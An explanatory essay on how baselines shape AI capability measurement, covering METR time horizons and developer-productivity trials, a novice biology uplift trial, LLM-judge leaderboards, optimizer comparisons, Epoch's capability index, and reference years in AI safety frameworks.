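By METR's definition, the older model has a horizon of four hours and the newer one somewhat less than 16. Measured against people, the older model keeps up only on tasks up to some length between one and four hours, while the newer model is ahead at every length in the table, so its human-relative horizon has no upper limit measurable with these tasks. A moderate improvement can therefore turn a horizon of a few hours into an unlimited one. This helps explain why the post finds better evidence of faster-than-exponential growth in its own measure than in METR's.

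METR has played down the human success rates because its baseliners had weak incentives to finish long tasks. A contractor who abandons a 16-hour task after three hours may have been able to finish it but decided it wasn't worth the trouble. ARC Prize's testers had a similar reason to skip hard puzzles. If many people quit for this reason, a comparison with their success rate would show that models are more persistent than badly motivated contractors, and AI would appear to reach human level too soon. The post argues that the human data, though imperfect, are a better guide to human-level ability than a fixed percentage.

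The post is right that a fixed 50 percent can't show whether a model has caught up with people. To show that, METR would have to pay baseliners enough to keep going and publish their failures alongside their times. But a manager deciding whether to give a task to a model needs to know how often the model succeeds, even if people also fail at the task. The METR author notes that people would automate certain tasks only if the success rate were 98 percent or more, and that the current task suite is too small to measure horizons at 99 percent.

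### What METR added in 2026

Human working time would be an uneven scale of difficulty for AI even if it were measured perfectly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 AI models and let the data determine how human time relates to difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of human time. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

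METR has developed other measures that don't depend on timing people on a task. In July 2026 it introduced the expenditure horizon, which compares what a person and an AI must spend to get the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR interviewed two leading contributors and asked an AI model to estimate the effort behind each record. Both methods suggested that each 1 percent gain in speed took about 16 hours of work, which METR valued at roughly $2,500. Each of the six AI models it tested was cheaper than people only up to a certain budget, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 across the models.

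METR stresses that this human figure is very uncertain. It comes from recollection and an AI's guess instead of a timed attempt. The contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, and METR counts those hours as part of the time needed to succeed, whereas the time horizon leaves them out.

The capability update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), keeps the time horizon but adds a second measure of capability, the MCI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update also extends the suite with tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Cost is one obvious reason to estimate these times rather than measure them. Paying three people $75 an hour to spend 100 hours each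 on a task would cost $22,500 before bonuses, and some of them might fail. But METR's earlier check found that its estimates were less accurate than even a single timed attempt, and that check is difficult to run on tasks that nobody has finished.

The update also includes open-ended tasks that test judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first task has much the same baseline as Epoch's test of its own office work, which is whether the organisation would want the result. This baseline doesn't require timing anyone, but it makes the verdict depend on the tastes of a few judges. Models still improved exponentially on tasks that a program can check, so the two kinds of evidence together make AI look less capable than the time horizon alone does.

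### Estimated hours at OpenAI

OpenAI now uses human hours to describe its own researchers' work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how often its coding agents completed research tasks without help:

| Estimated human work | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. Results also depended on the type of work. Agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. An average for "two-to-four-hour tasks" therefore depends on the mix of task types, which can change from month to month as researchers learn what to delegate.

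If one reads OpenAI's table the way METR reads its own data, the 50 percent horizon in October was about two or three hours, but METR had already put the horizon of Opus 4.6 at 12 hours in March. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a similar comparison at 80 percent success, using internal figures from OpenAI and Google. It finds that agents reach that rate on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for flawed tasks and tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Forecasts that extend METR's chart using Epoch's index give lengths 33 and 41 times as long. Naam concludes that such charts badly overstate what AI can do in real research.

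Part of this gap comes from the choice of human. METR counts the hours a capable newcomer would need. If OpenAI counts the hours a researcher who already knows the project would need, its figure for the same task will be much smaller. According to Naam, some estimates suggest that newcomers take up to ten times as long as experts. A tenfold difference would reduce the gaps of 33 and 41 times to about three and four times. Errors in the estimated hours could explain some of the rest, because METR found that noisy task lengths make 80 percent horizons look too short.

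The tasks also differ. METR's are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while OpenAI's are part of larger projects. Witkin notes that in METR's original study no model succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half of the tasks. Naam is therefore right that nobody should read a METR horizon as the length of job an AI can take over inside a company. Someone would have to time METR's contractors on a sample of OpenAI's tasks to find out how much of the gap is due to the workers and how much to the tasks.

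## Control groups that work without AI

A time horizon describes what a model can do by itself. But many developers use AI as an assistant, and METR has also tried to measure how much time it saves them. The baseline in these experiments is the time developers need without AI. In early 2025 METR could still hire people to provide that baseline, but within a year many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

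### Sixteen developers, with AI and without

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. METR recruited 16 open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

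There was no separate control group, because every developer worked under both conditions. METR compared the times:

change in time = (mean time with AI allowed / mean time with AI forbidden) − 1

Listing the tasks before the coin flip avoided a problem in some earlier studies, which had counted lines of code or contributions. AI can raise both counts without more work getting done, for example by writing longer code for the same function.

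The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, while experts in economics and machine learning predicted cuts of 39 and 38 percent respectively. Instead, tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent longer. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20 percent.

The choice of people probably contributed to this result. These developers knew their code extremely well, and an assistant has less to offer people who already know a project. METR's time horizons, by contrast, are based on people who are new to a project. Becker and colleagues warn that their result does not show that AI was useless in other settings, or that later models would fail to help in this one.

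The baseline was also not completely free of AI. On tasks where generative AI was forbidden, developers could still use search engines, some of which had AI built in. Any help from this AI would have made the two conditions more alike and moved the measured difference closer to zero, so it can't explain why AI appeared to slow people down.

### Developers who would not give up AI

METR started the experiment again in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part before, and cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The ten returning developers took 18 percent less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more (METR, 2026). The 47 new developers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so either group may have saved no time.

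METR does not trust these estimates, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent told METR they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it, even though the extra 18 hours would have earned that developer another $900 at $50 an hour.

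An invented example shows how this makes AI look less useful. Suppose a developer has eight ordinary tasks, on which AI saves a little time, and two large ones, on which it saves a lot:

| Tasks | Total time without AI | Total time with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary tasks | 16 hours | 14.4 hours | −10% |
| Two large tasks | 20 hours | 4 hours | −80% |
| All ten | 36 hours | 18.4 hours | −49% |

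If the developer submits only the eight ordinary tasks, METR will find a saving of 10 percent, although AI would cut the total time for all ten tasks nearly in half. The error is smaller if METR works with logarithms of the times, as it did in its first trial, because this gives long tasks less weight. The saving would then be 33 percent for all ten tasks and still 10 percent for the eight.

Holding back tasks before the coin flip does not bias the comparison, and 10 percent is the correct saving for the tasks that the developer submitted. Abandoning tasks after the coin flip does more damage. Some developers did this when they had to work without AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to that condition. Suppose the developer in the example submits everything, and the coin flip puts four ordinary tasks and one large task in each condition. With AI, the five tasks take an average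 of (4 × 1.8 + 2) / 5 = 1.84 hours. Without AI, the developer finishes the four ordinary tasks in 2 hours each and gives up on the large one. The saving then appears to be 1 − 1.84/2, or 8 percent, because the longest task is missing from the baseline.

Developers who decline to take part have a similar effect. If those who gain most from AI are the least willing to work without it, the trial is left with developers who gain less. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much time AI saves these developers.

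This argument depends on developers being able to tell, at least roughly, the tasks on which AI helps a lot from those on which it helps a little. If they had no idea, the tasks they held back would be much like the rest, and leaving them out would not bias the result. METR's first trial gave good reason to doubt that developers know where AI helps them, but their forecasts don't have to be accurate, and someone who expects a task to take 2 hours with AI and 20 without is unlikely to be completely wrong. The direction of the error is therefore plausible, but nobody knows its size.

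METR concluded from its interviews and surveys that developers had become choosier mainly because they expected more from AI. But it had also cut their pay by two-thirds, and because both changed at once, the trial can't separate their effects. Some developers also had trouble reporting their hours because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. Others said that the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions, so tasks that took the same time might not have produced equally good work.

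The change from 19 percent slower to 18 percent faster is therefore weak evidence of how much the tools improved. The two intervals overlap between 2 and 9 percent slower, and only ten of the original 16 people returned. METR still thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because of what participants told it.

### What could replace the missing baseline

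METR considered several other designs. Shorter experiments with better pay might persuade more people to work without AI for a few days. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would give developers less reason to hold back particular tasks, but those who depend on AI would have even more reason to stay away. This design would also be less precise, because differences between developers would no longer cancel out.

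METR could also do without a no-AI condition by testing agents on their own, asking developers careful questions about their time, or studying records of how they use AI. According to *Notas de investigación*, METR's list of its research notes, Amy Deng examined 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with a coding agent to find an upper limit on the time the agent saved. In another note, Thomas Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. He argued that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

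Kwa's calculation uses Anthropic's own past as the baseline, so nobody has to give up AI today. But the company's staff and projects, among other things, have changed since then, and the amount of code as a measure has the weakness that Becker and colleagues criticised in earlier studies. Kwa's estimate is sensibly much lower than the eightfold increase, but how much lower depends on the economic model.

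METR chose another solution for a pilot published in November 2026: it randomly assigned all participants to work with one of two Anthropic models. Everyone had the same task, making a script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older one, Opus 4.6, achieved in eight, a speed-up factor of about 1.8.

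Opus 4.6 thus replaced the no-AI condition, and no developer had to work without AI. METR set the tasks, so developers could not hold any back. Random assignment also makes this a much better comparison of the two models than asking developers which they find faster.

But the pilot did not measure how much AI helps in total. For that, METR would also need to know how much faster people are with Opus 4.6 than with no AI:

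total speed-up = speed-up from no AI to Opus 4.6 × speed-up from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5

If Opus 4.6 doubles people's speed on this task, the total is 2 × 1.8 = 3.6. If it makes no difference, the total is 1.8, and if it slows people down to 0.8 times their unaided speed, the total is about 1.4. The slowdown from the early-2025 trial can't be used to estimate Opus 4.6's effect here, because METR measured it with older models, on different tasks and with experts working on their own code.

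METR could build up a longer record by comparing each new model with the one before, much as the College Board linked editions of the SAT through shared questions. The uncertainty would grow with each comparison. If each measured speed-up might be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, and the errors are independent, the total after four comparisons could be off by a factor of 1.5^√4 = 2.25. Unless the chain included a no-AI condition, the result would be a speed-up over an early model rather than over working without AI.

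A ratio of 1.8 in time can also correspond to a small difference in the finished work. Suppose people with Opus 4.6 cut the script's running time from 100 minutes to 50 in the first four hours, and then only to 48 in the next four. Someone else who gets it to 48 minutes in 4.4 hours is 1.8 times as fast by METR's measure, but the people with Opus 4.6 had a script almost as good after four hours. Whether this happened depends on how quickly the gains slowed. The ratio also compares only active human time, so it doesn't measure what the AI cost to run or how long the whole job took.

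Finally, the pilot covers a single task with a clear numerical target. An agent can try a change to the script, time it and try another. Much research involves deciding what is worth trying, and models were much weaker at that kind of judgement in METR's capability tests from the same month. The pilot's result may therefore be too high for research as a whole.

### Novices with only the internet

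In biology, researchers have been able to keep a control group away from AI. They worry that AI could help untrained people acquire laboratory skills that can be misused. Luca Righetti recalls in a note for METR (2026) that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But it was unclear whether a novice could use such answers to get results in hands-on laboratory work.

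The usual baseline is people with internet access but no AI, since anyone can already look things up online. OpenAI's safety framework instead specifies the tools available in 2021. The usual baseline has become harder to define since search engines began putting AI-written answers above their results, because participants who never open a chatbot may still get help from AI.

The research group Active Site blocked these answers in the largest laboratory trial so far, run in the summer of 2025 with 153 novices. On their laptops and phones, the control group could use search engines, online textbooks and videos, but no known tool based on a language model (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The other group had all of this plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally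 block dangerous answers. Only 4 of the 76 people in the control group reported using AI to help with the study, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

The control group was also no more likely to give up. Over eight weeks, 12 of its members fell short of the required attendance, compared with 13 of the 77 in the AI group. Active Site had some advantages over METR here. It accepted only people who agreed to random assignment, and because the organisers set the tasks, participants could not hold back the work they expected to be worst without AI. As novices, they also had no habit of using AI for laboratory work to break.

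The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks that model part of the work of making a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the control group (6.6 percent) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. If just two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been about 1.2.

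The trial was imprecise because far fewer people succeeded than expected. The organisers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, while biology experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12 and 27 percent. At the control group's actual success rate, a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

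Results on the separate parts of the work were more favourable to AI. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the control group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. After seeing the results, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that the AI group's success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times the control group's, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* fairly describes this as a positive trend without statistical significance. A success rate more than about 2.6 times the control group's seems unlikely for these participants using models from mid-2025.

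A computer-based trial had a very different outcome. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The participants worked on eight sets of problems and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Experts with only the internet had also been scored on four of the sets, and novices with AI beat them on three of those.

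The two trials measured different things, so their results are compatible. In a written test, a novice can succeed by copying a correct answer from the model. Zhang found that models working alone often did better than novices who used them, so some participants would have scored higher by handing in the model's answer. In a laboratory, the novice still has to do the physical work. Both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see how the work is done.

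Keeping AI out of the internet-only control group also matters more in a written test, because an AI answer at the top of a search page could solve a question outright. If the control group saw such answers, the measured uplift would be too small.

Blocking these AI search answers is the better choice for measuring how much danger AI adds altogether, because they are part of what AI has added. A company that wants to know what its newest model adds to the tools people already have should allow them. Active Site's baseline suits the first purpose, but it represents a version of the internet that ordinary users are less and less likely to see.

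### Whether novices were the right people

Before the trial, experts disagreed about how much novices could do with the internet alone. Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, counts the control group's result among its main contributions, because later trials can be compared with it. The AI group's result is more out of date, because four leading models came out during the trial and stronger ones have since replaced them all. The control group's 6.6 percent is still the best available estimate of what such novices can do without AI. A later trial would still need its own control group, unless its participants, tasks and laboratory closely matched those of 2025.

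Active Site recruited these novices around Boston and paid them by the hour. They were not a sample of people who might want to misuse biology. Of the novices, 81 percent were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, although none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They were probably better prepared than most people without training. But someone with a serious purpose might work for longer than eight weeks and learn to use AI better. In the AI group, 40 percent never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. Righetti therefore warns that trials like this one may underestimate what AI can do outside them.

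The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. Their success rates therefore measure particular skills and provide little evidence about whether a novice could carry out such a project independently. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues add that nobody should use their result as an estimate of the worst case.

Novices are the right people to study when the question is whether AI gives dangerous skills to a very large group who now lack them. METR published Righetti's note with the caution that the trial directly addressed only this threat. A trained biologist starts much closer to success, so less help could make a difference. AI might also help expert teams with new designs instead of established methods. Finding little uplift among novices doesn't rule out either possibility.

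People with more training would also make a trial more informative for statistical reasons. In the formula for the standard error of an uplift, s² is p(1 − p) for a success rate p. With 76 people in each group, if AI doubles a success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, the difference is about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. If it doubles a rate from 30 to 60 percent, the difference is about 3.9 standard errors, and the trial would almost certainly detect it.

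However, Righetti expects trials with experts to be substantially harder to run than Active Site's, which cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. Experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the research is new, and the work needs stricter oversight. Biologists who already rely on AI may also be as reluctant as METR's developers to spend eight weeks in a control group without it.

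## Older models as the default opponent

In METR's November pilot, an older AI model took the place of the control group without AI. Chatbot evaluators have used older models as baselines for much longer, mostly because they can collect an old model's answers once and compare every new model with the same set.

### A fixed opponent and an AI judge

In AlpacaEval, the model under test and a reference model respond to the same instructions. A strong language model judges which response in each pair is better, and the score is the tested model's win rate. *RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on training chatbots, calls the test fast and cheap, and notes that AlpacaEval's developers checked the judge against 20,000 human annotations.

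GPT-4 Turbo replaced text-davinci-003 as the opponent once chatbots beat the older model too easily. It is also the usual judge, so it compares other models' responses with its own. If it rates responses in its own style more highly, every other model's win rate will be too low. The RainbowPO paper added a second judge, Meta's Llama 3 70B, but kept GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent.

A model's win rate also depends on the length of the opponent's responses, because AI judges tend to favour longer ones. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction for this. A logistic regression predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two responses. The evaluators then set that difference to zero and recalculate the win rate. Suppose a model wins 60 percent of its comparisons, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If its extra length multiplies the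 odds by 1.5, the corrected odds are even and the corrected win rate is 50 percent. The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of chatbot responses, from 0.93 to 0.98.

*Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes Arena Bench, one of the automatic tests built by the group behind Chatbot Arena. Every model faced GPT-3.5 Turbo from March 2023 on 350 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time, in case it favoured whichever came first. A decisive win counted as three wins, which pushes strong models even closer to the maximum score. A model that wins 90 percent of its comparisons decisively and narrowly loses the rest scores 2.7 / 2.8, or 96 percent.

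Arena-Hard, the group's later test with more difficult prompts, started with a stronger opponent, GPT-4 from March 2023. Its 2025 version switched to OpenAI's o3-mini for most prompts and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing.

### Why an easy opponent hides differences

Suppose one model beats the old reference 90 percent of the time and another beats it 92 percent of the time. To estimate how the two would do against each other, one can use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and gives each competitor a single strength, π. In the form that *Language Model Council* (2024) uses,

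chance that i beats j = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Only the ratios between strengths matter, so the reference can have a strength of 1. The first model then has a strength of 9, because 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.90, and the second has 11.5, because 11.5 / 12.5 = 0.92. If they meet, the second should win

11.5 / (11.5 + 9) ≈ 0.56

or 56 percent of the time. Its lead over an even result is 6 points, three times the 2-point gap between the published scores.

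The smaller gap is also harder to distinguish from chance. With 350 prompts per model and independent errors, the standard error of the difference between 90 and 92 percent is about 2.2 points, which is larger than the difference. In 350 direct comparisons, the standard error would be about 2.7 points and the stronger model's win rate would be about 6 points above 50 percent, a lead that would rarely occur by chance.

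A stronger opponent widens the gap between the two models' scores. Suppose the new opponent beats the old one 95 percent of the time, which gives it a strength of 19. The two models' win rates become 9 / 28 = 32 percent and 11.5 / 30.5 = 38 percent. Both published scores fall sharply even though neither model has changed, but the gap between them grows from 2 points to nearly 6.

The same replacement makes weak models harder to tell apart. Two models that beat the old opponent 20 and 30 percent of the time would beat the new one 1.3 and 2.2 percent of the time. An evaluator who wants to distinguish the newest models therefore has to keep changing the opponent, and after each change, new scores can't be compared with earlier published ones unless someone reruns the old models or converts their results.

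### When preferences go round in a circle

The Bradley-Terry conversion assumes that preferences are transitive. If A is stronger than B, A should have the higher win rate against every opponent. Under this assumption, the choice of reference can affect how precise a ranking is, but can reverse it only by chance.

AI judges don't always behave this way. A judge might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity, and C to A for its detail. Each possible reference then produces a different ranking:

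| Reference model | Ranking by win rate |
|---|---|
| A | C, A, B |
| B | A, B, C |
| C | B, C, A |

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested groups of three models, drawn from a pool of 20, in the AlpacaEval set-up. It found that a judge can prefer model A to B and B to C but not A to C, and that rankings can depend on the reference chosen. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, preferences were least consistent when the three models were about equally good. GPT-3.5 Turbo did not show this pattern, so the pattern may be specific to some judges.

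An old, weak opponent compresses the scores of the best models. A new one of similar strength spreads them out, but if the pattern does hold for a judge, these are the comparisons it makes least consistently. Large gaps on a leaderboard are fairly reliable with either opponent, though the order of two neighbours near the top may depend on which one is used.

One remedy is to compare all the models with each other. For 20 models this takes 190 pairings, instead of 19 if one of them serves as the reference. The Bradley-Terry model can reduce the work by estimating the missing pairings, as Chatbot Arena does with its human votes. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), this requires unbiased sampling of the comparisons, transitive rankings, and a chain of comparisons that connects every model to every other. Comparing all the models averages over circular preferences without resolving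 them, and the ranking then depends on the whole pool of models.

### Default methods and their settings

A reference model's stored answers stay the same, but researchers who develop training methods often use a baseline that can be strong or weak under the same name. In language-model training, this baseline is usually AdamW, an optimizer (a rule for adjusting a model's internal numbers after each batch of data). AdamW's speed depends on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how large the adjustments are. Poor settings make it slow, so almost any competing optimizer looks fast by comparison.

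Developers of newer optimizers have claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW does. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) tested ten optimizers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and different amounts of training data, with careful tuning. Many of the speed-ups turned out smaller than claimed. The fastest optimizers were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models and only 1.1 times as fast on the largest. Since

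time saved = 1 − 1 / speed-up

they saved 29 percent of the training time on the smallest models and 9 percent on the largest. A twofold speed-up would have saved half.

The fall from 1.4 to 1.1 comes from model size, since AdamW was well tuned throughout. A researcher who tests only small models can therefore overstate a method's value even with a fair baseline. Stopping training early can also mislead, because the ranking of two optimizers may reverse as the learning rate falls towards the end of training.

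Tuning the baseline can change the measured speed-up of a new optimizer. For example, if the new optimizer needs 100 hours to train a model and AdamW needs 150 with settings copied from an earlier paper, the speed-up is 1.5. If AdamW needs only 110 hours with settings chosen for this model, the speed-up is 1.1.

Something like this happened with Google's language model BERT. In 2019, You and colleagues reported that their optimizer LAMB outperformed Adam, AdamW's predecessor, when each batch contained 16,384 or more examples. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) then tuned five of Adam's settings separately for each of BERT's two training phases. With batches of 32,768, Adam reached a training loss of 1.277, compared with LAMB's 1.342 (lower is better). This removes the evidence that LAMB was better, but it doesn't prove that Adam is, because more tuning might also have improved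 LAMB.

A familiar baseline is especially likely to get too little tuning. Its usual settings seem safe to copy because they have worked before, even though people chose them for other models and data. Researchers have to try many settings to get a new method working, but they have less reason to spend the same effort on the method they hope to beat. Every trial also costs money, and one BERT training run could take three days on 16 of Google's specialised chips. Researchers can undertune a baseline without acting in bad faith, and readers can't detect it unless the paper reports how much tuning each method received.

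### An index with many opponents

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) has no single opponent. It grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper by researchers at Epoch and Google DeepMind on how to compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. If α is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model with a benchmark in the opponent's place, and C and D are the logarithms of the two strengths. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent.

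The slope determines how fast the expected score rises with a model's capability. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two of the benchmarks, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models in that range better, while WeirdML remains useful over a wider range.

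Models tested on several benchmarks put those benchmarks on a common scale, much as shared questions linked editions of the SAT. Suppose an old model scores 50 percent on an easy benchmark, a new model scores 50 percent on a hard one, and neither was tested on the other benchmark. A third model scores 90 percent on the easy benchmark and 30 percent on the hard one. If both slopes are 0.1, the third model's capability is 22 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and about 8 below the hard one's, so the new model is about 30 points ahead of the old one. In practice, Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once.

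Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, MMLU, SuperGLUE, two versions of ARC-AGI and METR's time horizons, and reports scores for 264 models. Epoch adjusts the scores for guessing and for known errors. For example, the first version of its mathematics test FrontierMath had mistakes in 43 percent of the lower-tier problems, so the highest possible score was 57 percent. A raw score of 40 percent becomes 40 / 57, or 70 percent.

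The choice of benchmarks can decide which model leads. In September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on the general index, with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. On the software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. A general index with more software tests and fewer mathematics tests might have reversed the order.

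### Two anchors

The estimates have no natural unit, so Epoch fixes the scale with two models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, always gets 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, always gets 150. If c is a model's capability on the raw scale, then

ECI = 130 + 20 × (c − c of Sonnet) / (c of GPT-5 − c of Sonnet)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only one fixed point, and any model can be set to zero, because adding the same constant to the logarithm of every strength changes no prediction (*AutoEval Done Right*, 2024). *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a computer science benchmark with its own version of the index, sets Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 to zero. It also fixes the unit at ten points per step on the logarithmic scale, so an agent 10 points above a task's difficulty should pass about 73 percent of the time. Epoch's formula needs a second anchor to fix the unit, because rescaling the slopes can offset any change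 in it.

The choice of anchors is arbitrary and doesn't affect the ranking. Choosing two other models would relabel the scale, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. But the anchors' raw capabilities are estimates, and revising either one can change the score of every model except the anchors. Suppose Sonnet's raw capability is 2, GPT-5's is 4 and a newer model's is 5.6. The newer model gets 130 + 20 × 3.6 / 2 = 166. If new data lower the estimate for GPT-5 to 3.85, GPT-5 still gets 150 and the newer model gets 130 + 20 × 3.6 / 1.85 ≈ 169, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

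### From 166 to 169

GPT-6 Astra's published score rose from 166 to 169. Barry and Lee gave the first figure on 16 September 2026, and Epoch's newsletter gave the second on 11 November, when it also reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. A week before the newsletter, Epoch had changed the statistical method behind the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) justifies the change on the grounds that the new method measures uncertainty better.

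Judging by the dates, the new method is the most likely cause of Astra's rise, but ordinary updates may have contributed. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that scores can shift even for models with no new results, because it fits all the data together. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI's table from the start of September, before the change of method, listed them at 162.5 and 161.7. Astra's rise was larger than these increases, but similar to the uncertainty Epoch stated for the leading models. Fable 5's 90 percent interval, for example, ran from 159.3 to 165.8.

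Two features of the new method could raise the capability estimates of the strongest models. The old method, described in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, chose the values that minimised the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. It also included a small penalty that pulled all capabilities towards zero on the raw scale, most strongly for the models furthest from zero. The new method has no such penalty.

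The new method also gives near-perfect scores more influence on a model's estimated capability. The old method counted a miss of 3 percentage points the same at 97 percent as at 50 percent. The new one assumes less random variation near the ends of a benchmark's score range, so a 3-point miss at 97 percent counts roughly as much as a 9-point miss in the middle.

The new formula can't handle a score of exactly 100 percent, so Epoch enters 99.9 percent instead. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the index depends on this choice. It could, because on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, an expected score of 99.9 percent puts a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99 percent puts it only 22 points above. A model's other results keep its index from moving anywhere near that far, and Epoch now requires at least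 four scores between 10 and 90 percent before it includes a model. Still, the strongest models have the most scores near 100 percent, so the choice affects them most.

Anyone comparing models on the index should therefore use scores from the same update. Fable 5.2's score of 174 is 5 points above Astra's November score and 8 points above Astra's September score, but the 3-point difference does not reflect an improvement in any model.

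A researcher can also check whether a conclusion holds on a different scale. *Frontier Lag* (2026) uses the index to study how far the AI models in academic papers trail the best available ones. It repeated its analysis with Chatbot Arena scores and with an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, and its main result kept the same direction on both. On the Arena scale the median gap was about 94 points, which under the Bradley-Terry model means the better model would win about 63 percent of votes.

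## Reference years in AI safety thresholds

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks that say how capable a model may become before the company needs stronger safeguards. Some thresholds compare the present with an earlier period. OpenAI asks how much more a novice can do with a new model than with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic asks whether AI is now improving twice as fast as it used to. These baselines stay fixed while conditions change, which was also a problem with the SAT's 1941 reference group. The choice of baseline matters more here because the companies have said they will act when a threshold is crossed.

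### OpenAI's tools of 2021 and researchers of 2024

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance (relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021)" that enables them to create a known threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the field.

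OpenAI also uses 2021 when it decides which dangers to track. The harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at the same scale or cost with existing tools (for example, those available as of 2021) but without the most advanced AI.

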